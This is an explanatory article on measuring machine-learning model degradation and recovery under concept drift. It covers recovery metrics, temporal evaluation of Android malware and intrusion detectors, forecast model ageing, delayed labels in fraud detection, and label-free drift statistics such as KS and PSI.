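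Shaker and Hüllermeier define maximum performance loss as the largest value of (S − C) ÷ S, where the baseline S is the lower of the two pure curves at each moment. With both pure curves at 0.90, the example's loss is 0.20 ÷ 0.90, or 22%. If the new emails were harder, and even a classifier trained only on them reached just 0.80, the loss would be 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or 12.5%, because half of the fall would come from the harder emails rather than the adaptation. *Employing chunk size adaptation to overcome concept drift* (Kozal, Guzy and Woźniak, 2021) describes the same metric as a plain difference rather than a ratio, so readers should check which version a paper reports.

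The design also gives a rough minimum for an algorithm's accuracy during the drift. A model trained on A gets at least λ × α of the mixed cases right, where α is its accuracy on A, even if it fails on every new case. A model trained on B gets at least (1 − λ) × β right, where β is its accuracy on B. The larger figure is a lower bound on what the best available model could achieve, so an algorithm that falls below it is less accurate than the old or the new model would be. The standard is weak, since it is only 0.45 at the midpoint when both accuracies are 0.90.

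Shaker and Hüllermeier tried the method on six algorithms. One of them, IBLStreams, stores past cases and classifies each new one by its most similar neighbours. Another maintains a decision tree and replaces outdated branches. The researchers created a drift in a set of 8,124 mushroom descriptions by swapping the labels for edible and poisonous. Both algorithms recovered to the best attainable level, but the tree's accuracy fell drastically first, a difference that restoration time alone would not show. The tree's accuracy probably fell so far because it had to replace its structure piece by piece.

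On a set of 683 breast cancer cases with swapped labels, the tree never recovered. IBLStreams did, though it dropped below the lower bound during the drift. The researchers suspect the stream was too short for the tree to recover, so they advise using streams long enough for every curve to level off. Otherwise, the tester can't tell a slow recovery from a failed one.

The direction of the drift mattered too. FLEXFIS, an algorithm for predicting numbers, failed to recover when its task changed from predicting a distance to predicting the cube of that distance, which is harder. It recovered when the change went the other way. Testing only a change to an easier task would therefore overstate how well a model recovers.

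### Metrics for a single stream

Testers can't always build two pure streams. For example, a bank that replays its own records has one sequence of emails, which mixes old and new patterns from the start. Several metrics need only a single curve, but they have drawbacks.

Haug, Tramountani and Kasneci (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, knew of no sensible measures of adaptation and defined two. Drift performance deterioration is the average error over W time steps from the start of the drift, minus the average error over the W steps before it:

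DPD = (1/W) × [sum of errors from t_d to t_d + W − 1, minus sum of errors from t_d − W to t_d − 1]

Here t_d is the time the drift begins, week 4 in the example. With W = 4, the average error rises from 0.10 to 0.2325, so the deterioration is about 0.13. With W = 2 it is 0.15, and with W = 1 it is 0.10. A short window can miss the worst of the dip and a long one includes part of the recovery, so readers can interpret the value only if the paper also states W.

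Drift restoration time is the number of steps from t_d until the error is first no higher than its average before the drift. This is the strict rule of full return, and the email classifier never satisfies it. The definition can also be too lenient because it requires only one good reading. If drift builds up gradually, the reading at t_d may still be normal, and the formula gives a restoration time of zero before performance has fallen. If testers compute the error case by case, a single correct answer has an error of zero and counts as full restoration. Testers could avoid most of this problem by using large batches and requiring performance to stay at the target for several readings in a row.

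Both formulas need the exact time of the drift. Haug and colleagues note that without it, nobody can tell whether a change in performance came from drift, noise or an unstable model.

Kozal and colleagues had no pure streams either, so they replaced restoration time with a metric called sample restoration. It counts the cases that arrive between the start of the drift and the moment when accuracy reaches a share p of the best level the model achieves after its lowest point. In the example that best level is 0.88, so the target is 0.836 for p = 0.95, which the classifier reaches in week 8, and 0.792 for p = 0.90, which it reaches in week 7.

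When a model learns in batches, it is useful to count the cases it needs to recover. Kozal and colleagues trained the same algorithm on batches of different sizes and found that it needed roughly the same number of batches to recover each time. Counting batches therefore makes the versions look equally fast, even though the version with large batches needs far more cases to recover and gives its users many more poor predictions.

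Sample restoration is a weak metric on its own because its target depends on the model's later performance. Suppose a classifier falls from 0.90 to 0.70 and then settles at 0.72. The target is 0.95 × 0.72 = 0.684, which is below the lowest point of the dip, so the model would count as restored even when it was performing worst. A short sample restoration therefore indicates a good recovery only if the recovery level is also high.

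Smoothing affects all of these metrics. Haug and colleagues describe two common methods, one that averages performance over a sliding window and one that gradually reduces the influence of older readings. Both make a curve easier to read, but they also make a dip shallower and longer. With a two-week average, the email classifier's lowest point rises from 0.70 to 0.725, and it returns to the 95% level in week 9 instead of week 8. Smoothing alone therefore makes the repair appear to take five weeks instead of four.

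### Why the worst model scored best on "antifragility"

Some researchers also measure antifragility, which Koenig and colleagues define as resilience that improves from one disruption to the next. Their tool computes a resilience metric, such as minimum performance, for each dip and scores how the metric changes between dips. If the metric worsens every time, the score is 0. If it sometimes improves and sometimes worsens, the score lies between 0 and 1 and reflects the balance between the two. If it never worsens, the score is 1 plus the average rate of improvement.

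In the gas-sensor case, Koenig and colleagues averaged the antifragility scores for minimum performance, recovery rate and adaptive capacity, which produced a badly misleading ranking. The classifier that was never updated had the highest average, although it was the least accurate of the four. A lifelong-learning classifier that was among the most accurate had the lowest.

Koenig and colleagues had not expected this result. It may have arisen because the score compares each model only with its own past. Suppose the lowest accuracy in three successive dips is 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 for one model and 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 for another. The first model scores above 1 and the second scores 0, although the second is far more accurate in all three dips. A poor model also has much more room to improve than an excellent one, whose accuracy can hardly change except by falling. Since nobody was repairing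 the fixed classifier, any improvement must have come from the data, such as a run of readings that happened to resemble its training examples.

The scores also changed with the method of finding dips. The tool's quickest method looks for local peaks and treats everything between two peaks as a dip. Small fluctuations can then become dips in their own right. If the email classifier's accuracy in weeks 6 and 7 had been 0.78 and 0.77 instead of 0.75 and 0.82, week 6 would be a small peak, and the method would find two dips instead of one:

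| | Weeks 3 to 6 | Weeks 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum performance | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Recovery rate | 0.33 per week | 0.50 per week |
| Adaptive capacity | 0.87 | 1.13 |

All three metrics improve from the first dip to the second, so the classifier scores above 1 on each. But it recovered only once, and the second dip was a one-point drop during that recovery.

Another method marks a dip wherever performance is below a threshold. With a threshold of 80%, it would mark the whole period as a single dip for the fixed gas classifier. Koenig and colleagues recommend a method that fits a series of straight lines to the curve to identify its steady stretches. This method handles noise better, but it took an average of 175 seconds per system, while the others take less than one second.

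On the gas data, the straight-line method found fewer dips. It found only one for the lifelong-learning classifier, which therefore got no score, since the score measures change between dips. Two of the other classifiers scored 0, and the fixed classifier's score almost doubled. Scores from so few dips are hardly informative, because two dips allow only one comparison. Any metric that changes between them scores either 0 or more than 1, and the difference may be due to chance.

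In a degradation-and-recovery test, the testers know when they introduced each drift, so they can use the tool's option to mark the dips by hand. This removes the uncertainty about how many disruptions there were, but the antifragility score would still rank a bad model above a good one if the bad model were improving.

### Slow adaptation or harder data?

A fall that lasts for months may mean that a model is slow to adapt, or that the later data are harder for any model to classify. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle argue in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that benchmarks routinely fail to distinguish the two. Benchmarks usually compare a model's accuracy on data from its training period with its accuracy on later data, and count the gap as a failure to adapt.

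The paper's remedy is to divide by the performance of an "oracle", a model of the same kind that has been trained on data from the later period. If A(t, τ) is the accuracy at time τ of a model trained on data from time t, then the temporal transfer ratio is

g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) ÷ A(τ, τ)

with any value above 1 cut to 1. A ratio of 0.9 means that the old model keeps 90% of the accuracy that retraining would have achieved. The temporal adaptation score applies the same division to averages over several later periods.

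In one test, models classified the gender of students in American high school yearbook portraits from 1930 to 2013. Photographs of male and female students became harder to tell apart over the decades. Around 1970, one model was about 99% accurate on images from its own period and 77% accurate on later ones, a gap of 22 points. Its temporal adaptation score was nevertheless about 90%. This implies that retrained models would have averaged around 86% on the later images, so roughly 13 of the 22 points came from harder data. The other nine came from the model being out of date, and are the most that retraining could have recovered.

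The same calculation can change the conclusion about the email classifier. If a classifier trained only on the new emails reaches 0.88, the recovery in week 8 is complete and further work on the model is pointless. If it reaches 0.93, the email classifier is close to its old level but has reached only 95% of the attainable score. Shaker and Hüllermeier's stream B serves the same purpose as the oracle, because it shows how well the algorithm does when it learns the new pattern from the start.

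Dividing by an oracle has its own drawback, because each method has a different oracle. In a test on satellite images, a model that was trained further on each new year's images had an accuracy of 32.5% on its own period and 27.1% on later years. A model with a technique for preserving what it had learned reached 30.8% and 26.8%. Its adaptation score was higher, at 80.1% against 75.9%, even though it was less accurate on both periods. This happens because a mediocre method's oracle is also mediocre, and therefore easier to match. The score helps to explain a fall in performance, but accuracy is a better basis for choosing between models.

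Iovine and colleagues also propose two measures of how long a model lasts. One is the stability horizon, the largest number of periods h for which the transfer ratio g(t, t + h) is at least a chosen level. Under this formula, the ratio could fall below that level and recover within the horizon, so testers might prefer to end the horizon at the first such drop.

The drift horizon is the time it takes for changes in accuracy since training to add up to more than a chosen limit, after a small tolerance is subtracted from each change. It does not use the oracle, so harder data can shorten it even for a model that adapts perfectly. Because it counts changes in either direction, an improvement in accuracy can shorten it too.

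On the satellite images, the drift horizon was between 6.0 and 6.7 years for all six methods. The researchers could observe only six years after training, and they recorded a 7 whenever a model had not passed the limit by then. This happened in eight out of ten cases for the model with continued training, so the average of 6.4 years mostly reflects when the observation ended. This is a simpler explanation for the similar horizons than the paper's interpretation that adaptation stops working beyond a common point.

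The same mistake can also be made with restoration times. Suppose three test runs recover in four, five and six weeks, and a fourth has not recovered when the test ends in week 10. Recording the fourth as 10 gives an average of 6.25 weeks, which is too low, and leaving it out lowers the average further, to five. An accurate summary is that three of the four runs recovered within ten weeks, and the median across all four is between five and six weeks.

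All of these ratios require labels for the later data, and Iovine and colleagues compute them only after the whole period ends. They therefore can't serve as live alarms, but they can be used in a test where the testers already have the correct labels.

### Which numbers to report

Describing a dip takes more than one metric, but four cover most of what an operator needs. The maximum performance loss measures the dip's depth, the restoration time measures its length, the recovery level shows whether any damage remained, and the undivided area measures the total performance lost. The table shows why all four are necessary. In each case the expected accuracy is 0.90 and the restoration level is 95% of that, or 0.855.

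| What happened | Maximum loss | Restoration time | Recovery level | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 0.50 for one week, then 0.90 | 0.40 | 1 week | 100% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy of 0.85 for eight weeks, then 0.90 | 0.05 | 8 weeks | 100% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy of 0.86 for eight weeks and no recovery | 0.04 | never fell below the level | 96% | 0.32 and rising |

The 95% rule doesn't capture the permanent loss in the last row, although after ten weeks that loss will add up to as much as either of the others. Testers should choose the restoration level before the test, because afterwards they can easily find one that makes the result look good. Restoration time includes the detection delay, so reporting the two separately shows whether the time was spent noticing the problem or fixing it. The report should also include the curve so that readers can apply a different threshold.

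All of these numbers depend on an estimate of what performance would have been without the drift. The easiest estimate is the average before the drift, but it assumes that nothing else changed. A control run, in which the second copy of the system receives undisturbed data, removes that assumption. If a seasonal rise in unusual emails also lowers the control's score from 0.90 to 0.88 by week 8, then the disturbed copy has fully recovered, and even the strict rule gives a restoration time of four weeks.

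A test needs its own control rather than a figure from someone else's experiment. Haug and colleagues collected published results for one standard decision-tree algorithm on the same public dataset and found accuracies ranging from 66.8% to 80.3%. Differences in how researchers set up their evaluations produced this gap of more than 13 points, which is larger than many of the dips a test would look for.

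The control also shows how much of a dip could be noise. If the bank checks 1,000 emails a week, a true accuracy of 0.90 gives readings that typically vary by about one point. The lowest of 20 readings will usually be around 0.88 even when nothing is wrong, so the minimum exaggerates the damage. The gap between 0.90 and the example's final 0.88 could also be chance.

Repeating the test is the best protection against such accidents. Shaker and Hüllermeier recommend running the same experiment with many random orderings of the records and averaging the curves. Testers should also compute the metrics for each run before averaging, because an average curve can hide how deep the dips are. For example, if one run scores 0.70 in week 5 and 0.80 in week 6, and another scores 0.80 and then 0.70, their average is 0.75 in both weeks.

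Haug and colleagues describe an alternative that runs several copies of a model in parallel on one stream. Each new case goes to one randomly chosen copy for testing and to the rest for training. Testers can then use the spread between copies to check whether a difference between two models is larger than chance would produce. This takes several times as much computing. It also covers only variation in the model, so if engineers carry out the repair, the result of a single test may depend mostly on which engineers were on duty.

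## How quickly do deployed models degrade?

Published estimates range from a significant decline within about two weeks to no visible decline over several years. Most come from replaying dated records through a model that is never updated. Much of the evidence, including the fastest declines, comes from computer security, where attackers change their methods to get past detectors.

### Why random splits inflate scores

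By 2018, researchers had published F1 scores of up to 0.99 for detectors of malicious Android apps. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, argued that flawed tests had inflated such results. They retested two well-known detectors using 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, from the public archive AndroZoo. DREBIN checks an app's code for features such as the system functions it uses. MaMaDroid models which functions call which others.

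The usual test was ten-fold cross-validation, in which researchers shuffle the apps, divide them into ten parts, and test on each part after training on the other nine. DREBIN's F1 in this test was 0.91 and MaMaDroid's was 0.83. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, DREBIN's F1 fell to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's to 0.32.

Shuffling inflates the score because malware comes in families of closely related apps. A shuffled training set probably contains at least one member of every family, so most malicious apps in the test set have a relative in the training set. In real use, a detector must also classify apps from families that emerged after training.

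An unrealistically high share of malware in the test data can also raise F1 enough to hide degradation over time completely. A program that flagged every app would have an F1 of 0.18 if 10% of the apps were malware, but 0.95 if 90% were. Estimates of the real share on Android ranged from 6% to 19%, yet MaMaDroid's published F1 of 0.99 came from a test with 86% malware. When Pendlebury and colleagues used 90% malware for both training and testing, DREBIN scored 0.94 and MaMaDroid 0.96, even on later apps.

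They proposed three rules for a realistic test:

1. Every app in the training data must be older than every app in the test data.
2. The malicious and harmless apps in each test period must date from the same period. Otherwise a detector can score well by telling old apps from new ones. In a test that broke this rule, F1 was 0.77 for DREBIN and 0.65 for MaMaDroid.
3. The share of malware in the test data must be close to the share in real use.

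To summarise the resulting performance curve in one number, they introduced area under time (AUT):

AUT(f, N) = [1 ÷ (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] ÷ 2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the performance in test period k, usually measured by F1, and N is the number of periods. For evenly spaced readings, this is the same calculation as RESMETRIC's area under the curve. If F1 is 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60 in three successive months, the averages for each pair of adjacent months are 0.85 and 0.70, and the AUT is their mean, 0.775.

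Over 24 months, the AUT was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used DREBIN's features. DREBIN outperformed the network for the first few months, so the better choice depended on how long an operator planned to go without updating the model.

Because AUT is an average, it does not show how fast performance falls. A detector that stays at 0.58 for two years has the same AUT as one that falls steadily from 0.90 to 0.26.

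### Newer detectors and newer apps

Researchers still use AUT. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a benchmark that uses it to rank detectors trained on apps from 2017 to 2019 and tested on apps from 2020 to 2022. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) calculated AUT for DREBIN and four other detectors on two existing datasets, APIGraph and Transcendent, which both follow the three rules and cover 2014 to 2018. They trained each detector on one year's data and tested it on the next year's, for four training years. The table gives the average AUT and its standard deviation across those years.

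| Detector | APIGraph | Transcendent |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.88 ± 0.02 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |
| DeepDREBIN | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0.70 ± 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.72 ± 0.09 | 0.56 ± 0.16 |
| RAMDA | 0.73 ± 0.09 | 0.57 ± 0.11 |
| HCC | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.06 |

The starting year could change a result a lot. On Transcendent, DeepDREBIN had an AUT of 0.55 when trained on 2016 data and tested on 2017 data, but 0.82 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend reporting the average and spread over several starting dates, as the table does.

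The gap between the two datasets is harder to explain, since they cover the same years. One difference is how they define malware. Both use VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs, but APIGraph requires 15 detections to label a file as malware, while Transcendent requires four. A high threshold leaves out malware that is hard to recognise. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt APIGraph with a threshold of two, HCC's AUT over the last 18 months averaged 0.68, compared with 0.84 on the original.

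The source of the apps also matters. Almost all of APIGraph's harmless apps were available on Google Play, while 82% of its malware was in VirusShare, a collection of malicious files. In a separate experiment, Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other markets. Its F1 was 0.90 when the test apps came from the same sources and 0.08 when they swapped the sources, because DREBIN had mostly learned to tell where an app came from.

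A change of app market can also look like ageing. DREBIN's F1 was 0.78 when Chow and colleagues trained and tested it on Google Play apps, but 0.27 when they tested the same detector on apps from other markets. They did not order the training and test apps by date, so ageing was not the reason for the drop. If the mix of markets in a dataset changes from year to year, a replay will show a decline that would not occur in a detector used on a single market.

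The apps in those two datasets are no newer than 2018. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (*LAMDA*, 2025) collected more than a million apps from 2013 to 2025 and trained four standard models on the first two years. They report F1 rather than AUT. F1 was 95% to 97% on held-out months from the training years, 53% to 59% on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 42% to 48% on apps from 2018 onwards.

Some of that fall may come from the mix of apps. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps but found too little malware in 2017 and from 2023 to 2025, and F1 tends to drop when malware is rarer. But the models also became much worse at finding malware. The share they missed, which doesn't depend on the mix, rose from 2–5% to more than half in 2016 and 2017, and then to 64–70%.

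Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *McNdroid*, tested whether models degrade more slowly when they use other kinds of evidence than an app's code. They recorded what each app did in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Models that used these records started with an F1 of 77–85%, which fell to 35–40% on later apps and 25–33% on the most recent ones. Models that used features of the code started at around 90% and ended at around 30%, so using records of behaviour did not clearly reduce degradation.

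The decline was not always steady. One model that combined several kinds of evidence had an F1 of 93% at first, 40% on later apps and 48% on the most recent ones.

Even measurements of the same detector can differ widely. *Moirae* (2026) and *MARD* (2026) both report the F1 of a detector called DroidEvolver on AndroZoo apps. For 2021, *Moirae* reports 60% and *MARD* reports 14%. Both papers introduce a competing detector, so their researchers had little reason to get the best performance from DroidEvolver. DroidEvolver can also update itself as new apps arrive, and the results may depend on whether the testers allowed that.

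### What goes out of date

Malware detectors degrade because new malware families appear and, evidently, because existing families change. *AndroTruth* (2025) tests classifiers that assign malware to families, using the same families for training and testing. The classifiers still did much worse on later apps than in shuffled tests.

In a master's thesis at the University of Illinois, *Measuring Concept Drift in Malware and Network Intrusion Detection Models*, Zhang (2024) trained a neural network on Android apps from the first three months of 2015 and tested it on apps from the next 81 months. F1 fell over time when Zhang didn't update the network, but stayed high when Zhang retrained it every month on the latest three months of data. Most of the fall therefore came from the model being out of date.

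Zhang retrained the network in two ways, either choosing a new set of 20,000 features each month or keeping the features chosen in early 2015. The two versions performed almost equally well, even though only about 2,100 of the original features still appeared in any app by the end of 2021. Operators may therefore be able to use the same list of features for years, but the weight the model gives each feature needs regular updating.

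In the same experiment on Windows files from 2017 and 2018, F1 dropped suddenly by 17% in early 2018 and stayed at the lower level, instead of declining gradually. The dataset's creators had deliberately included in the 2018 files malware that was harder to detect, so the drop partly reflects how they built the dataset.

### Network intrusions and RAND's shelf life

Intrusion detectors look for attacks in network traffic, which changes whenever an organisation adds software or moves a service, even if the attackers do nothing new. Intrusion detectors have the fastest reported decline of any of these systems. According to *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets* (2025), Viegas and colleagues (2020) analysed five years of traffic and found that detectors became significantly less effective within about two weeks of training.

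Zhang's thesis also includes records from a working security operations centre, where a team monitors an organisation's network and responds to alerts. The records contain verified attacks and many false alarms. Zhang found data drift in them and reports that a detector handled it better when its features linked the activity of several computers. The finding is useful because it comes from live operations, but an operator cannot infer from the presence of drift how quickly performance will fall.

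The speed of degradation also depends on which part of the detector researchers measure. An intrusion detector usually gives each connection a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers often evaluate the scores with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless connection (0.5 is no better than guessing). In *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), two versions of a detector still had an AUC of 0.84 to 0.86 on traffic from a later period, but they caught only 8% of attacks at their fixed threshold because most attack scores had dropped below it.

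Haque and colleagues' results show a milder version of this. Their neural network's AUC had stopped falling by 2016, at 0.83 in 2016 and 2017 and 0.84 in later years, while its F1 fell from 57% to 48%. F1 is the better measure for operators who act on alarms because, unlike AUC, it depends on the threshold for raising one.

*Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Steier, Van Hegewald and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, found drift in standard datasets for both intrusion and malware detection. It recommends a "dataset segmentation test" for every AI-based security system. The test measures a data decay rate, which is used to calculate the system's shelf life, the time until it needs complete retraining.

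A simple version of the calculation divides dated records into monthly segments, trains a model on the first and tests it on each of the others. Suppose F1 is 0.90 in the first month after training, 0.87 in the second and 0.84 in the third, and the organisation needs at least 0.75. Then

shelf life = (0.90 − 0.75) ÷ 0.03 per month = 5 months after the first reading.

This calculation assumes that the decline continues in a straight line. It also uses a single starting month, and Chow and colleagues' results suggest that another month could give a very different answer. An organisation would do better to repeat the calculation from many starting months and plan around the shorter estimates.

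Steier and colleagues also recommend statistical checks such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the distribution of one feature in two periods. For every value, the test calculates the share of records at or below that value in each period, and its result is the largest difference between the two shares. If 30% of connections lasted less than a second last year and 50% do now, the result is at least 0.20. The test can confirm that the inputs have changed, but estimating a model's shelf life requires measuring its performance.

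A short shelf life also limits how good a model can be in the first place, according to the RAND study, because there are fewer examples to learn from if only recent data are useful. A detector that goes out of date in two weeks may have only a few weeks of relevant traffic for training.

### Weather, flights, hospitals and stocks

Models can also degrade when nobody is trying to evade them. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) used 32 datasets to predict flight delays at 15 US airports, the prices of 11 stocks, delays at four outpatient facilities, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. They avoided datasets in which the predicted quantity changed abruptly.

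Four types of model were tested on each dataset: ridge regression, which fits a linear formula; a random forest, which averages many decision trees; gradient boosting, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors; and a neural network. All were fairly good at the start, with an R² of 0.7 to 0.9, meaning they explained 70% to 90% of the variation in the predicted quantity.

The researchers then simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random date t₀, trained a model on the previous year of data, and tested it dT days later. They measured ageing with the ratio

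E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) ÷ MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between predictions and actual values. A ratio of 1 means that the model is as accurate as it was when new. At a ratio of 2, its typical error has grown by about 41%.

Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. This shows how common degradation was but not how fast or severe, because the paper does not state how large a rise in error counted as degradation. Elsewhere, the researchers treat a model as accurate while its mean squared error is less than twice its initial value. This is a loose standard for a model that starts out weak. If the variation in the data stays the same, doubling the mean squared error lowers an R² of 0.9 to 0.8, but an R² of 0.7 to 0.4.

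The declines took several shapes:

- In gradual declines, the error grew no faster than a straight line and sometimes shrank again.
- In explosive declines, a model worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On one weather dataset, the neural network was accurate for about a year before its error shot up, while ridge regression stayed accurate on the same data.
- In some cases the results became less predictable, as the gap between the best and worst quarters of the simulations widened. The median error could still look acceptable.
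- Some errors rose and fell in a yearly cycle, including for flight and hospital delays, where the data showed no obvious seasons. A neural network trained on three months of weather had stronger cycles and higher peaks than one trained on a full year.
- Some errors clustered around a few typical values, and the researchers warn that a model could switch erratically between them.

The straight-line shelf life calculation would miss an explosive decline, because the early readings show no sign of it. If performance follows a yearly cycle, a test six months after training may wrongly suggest that a model is no longer usable, and a test after 12 months may wrongly suggest that it has barely degraded.

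Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon that drift can trigger but not fully explain. Their main evidence is that two models can age differently on the same data. This shows that models differ in their sensitivity to drift, but not that a model can age without drift. A fixed model's expected error can change only if P(X, Y) changes. Choosing random starting dates does not remove drift, because each test still uses data from a later period than the training data. The predicted quantity did not change abruptly, but it could still have changed slowly, or its relation to the inputs could have changed.

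The stock datasets, about a third of the total, are a poor guide to how fast a sensibly designed forecast would age. If a share price doubles and a model's percentage error stays the same, its mean squared error quadruples, so the ratio would show severe ageing even though the model is as accurate as ever in percentage terms. Random forests also can't predict a price above the highest one in their training data, so they will fail on any stock that keeps rising. These failures are real, but they come from a poor choice of model or target.

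*Dyport*, a biomedical benchmark, found gradual degradation over a longer period in models that suggest new hypotheses for scientists to investigate. The models were trained on data up to 2015 and tested on each year from 2016 to 2022, and the performance of every model declined. Models that diagnose patients could degrade at quite different speeds, since they depend on local patients and equipment as well as on published knowledge.

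### Why there is no common half-life

A half-life is the time in which performance falls by half. It is a fixed property of a model only if the decline is exponential, meaning that the model loses the same proportion of its remaining performance in every month. If a score falls from s₀ to s₁ in time t, the half-life would be

h = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(s₀ ÷ s₁)

The table shows this formula applied to published results for Android malware, with time measured between the midpoints of the test periods. LightGBM, one of the models Haque and colleagues trained, is a form of gradient boosting.

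| Detector and source | Earlier score | Later score | Implied half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM on LAMDA, Haque and colleagues | F1 of 97% (2013–14) | 59% (2016–17) | 4 years |
| The same model, later period | F1 of 59% (2016–17) | 47% (2018–25) | 15 years |
| LightGBM on APIGraph, Haque and colleagues | F1 of 86% (2013) | 68% (2015–18) | 10 years |
| DroidEvolver, *Moirae* | F1 of 92% (2017) | 60% (2021) | 7 years |
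| DroidEvolver, *MARD* | Recall of 78% (2018) | 8% (2021) | 11 months |

Estimates for this one task range from 11 months to 15 years. The first two rows describe the same model, whose decline slowed so much that its implied half-life more than tripled. The first and third rows show the same type of model on different datasets. Differences in how researchers build their datasets may explain much of the gap between those two rows, as they did for Chow and colleagues.

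Other curves may fit better. *An Evaluation Framework for Network IDS/IPS Datasets* uses a roughly logistic curve to estimate how a dataset loses relevance with age. This curve falls slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, which is closer to some of the declines that Vela and colleagues found. But it never rises, so it can't describe a seasonal cycle.

A more useful figure for an operator is the chance that a model of a given age is still good enough. Vela and colleagues calculated this for two of their datasets as the share of simulated deployments whose error ratio was still below 2. A bank could do the same by training 20 copies of its fraud classifier, each on data up to a different past date, and testing each copy on the data that followed. Suppose 19 of the 20 copies still meet the bank's target after three months, but only 12 do after six months. If the bank accepts a 5%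 risk of missing its target, it should update the classifier at least about every three months. This estimate is rough because copies with neighbouring start dates go through many of the same events, so 20 copies provide less information than 20 independent tests.

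## How is degradation noticed when correct answers arrive late?

An operator can measure a model's performance only after learning the correct answers, or labels. The time between a prediction and the arrival of its label is the label delay, and a fall in performance can go unnoticed for at least that long. Operators try to detect a fall sooner with drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when a model's inputs, outputs or errors seem to have changed.

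### Why labels arrive late

In card fraud, the label often comes from a chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes back a disputed payment. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) attributes the label's delay to the time cardholders need to notice the fraud and file a dispute. In the working system described in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), only 1% of the compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, though a large majority were blocked within a week to ten days. Some disputes take much longer. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), payment companies commonly allow 120 days or more when they evaluate a fraud model.

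Customer loss and loan default take longer to observe. A music service that predicts in January whether a subscriber will renew in March has to wait until March to check the prediction. A lender may wait years for a default, and it never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, point out that in such cases the model's own decisions determine which labels exist. If a lending model starts to reject applicants who would have repaid, the repayment records of approved loans won't show it.

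Incomplete labels can also be misleading. Suppose the bank's classifier flags 1,200 of a day's payments, and the bank lets them all through. Of these, 800 are fraudulent, and the classifier misses another 200 frauds. A day later, customers have reported 30% of the frauds, which includes 240 of the 800 flagged and 60 of the 200 missed. If the bank counts every undisputed payment as legitimate, precision appears to be 20% when it is 67%. Recall is still correct at 80%, because customers have reported the same share of caught and missed frauds. To avoid a false alarm, the bank should compare yesterday's precision with the precision it measured for earlier payments when they were also one day old.

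Prati and de Faria propose using the model's predicted probabilities to estimate its performance provisionally. Until its label arrives, a payment with a 20% predicted probability of fraud counts as 0.2 of a fraud and 0.8 of a legitimate payment. In their experiments, this corrected recall in some real settings but only partly corrected precision and F1. The estimate depends on the probabilities being accurate, and concept drift tends to make them inaccurate. Leest and colleagues instead estimate performance during the wait by reproducing the current shift in old labelled records.

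### Comparing new data with a reference sample

Some detectors need no labels. They compare recent inputs, or the model's confidence in its answers, with a reference sample from a period when the model worked well. One option is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test described earlier, which measures D = max |F_ref(x) − F_new(x)|, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. The detector raises an alarm if D is larger than chance would plausibly produce. For two samples of n records each, the usual 5% limit is about 1.36 × √(2 ÷ n), which is 0.136 for 200 records and 0.006 for 100,000. A system that handles many records will therefore raise alarms over tiny changes. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues (2022), in which every KS test was highly significant but none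 of the changes mattered in practice.

The population stability index (PSI), which is common in banking, sorts values into bins and adds up the changes in their shares:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ ÷ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of reference records in bin i and qᵢ is the share of new ones. Suppose customers start making smaller payments:

| Payment | Reference share | New share | Contribution to PSI |
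|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10 | 25% | 40% | 0.071 |
| $10 to $30 | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| $30 to $100 | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Over $100 | 25% | 10% | 0.137 |

The total is 0.228. By a common rule of thumb, anything above 0.2 is a significant shift, although Solozobov notes that the rule has no theoretical basis or known error rate. The KS statistic for the same data is at least 0.20, because 70% of the new payments are below $30, compared with 50% of the old ones.

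PSI has the opposite weakness to the KS test, since it raises too many alarms when samples are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data that did not drift. With ten bins, PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on about 12 days at 150 records, and on fewer than two at 200. At 50 records a day, each bin holds about five, and chance alone can easily double or halve that number.

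No statistic computed without labels can detect a change in P(Y|X) if the inputs' distribution, P(X), stays the same. Solozobov injected drift into about 590,000 card transactions and simulated waits of 30 to 180 days for labels. Label-free monitoring detected every change in the inputs but missed concept drift when P(X) stayed constant. It would also miss fraudulent payments that look like legitimate ones.

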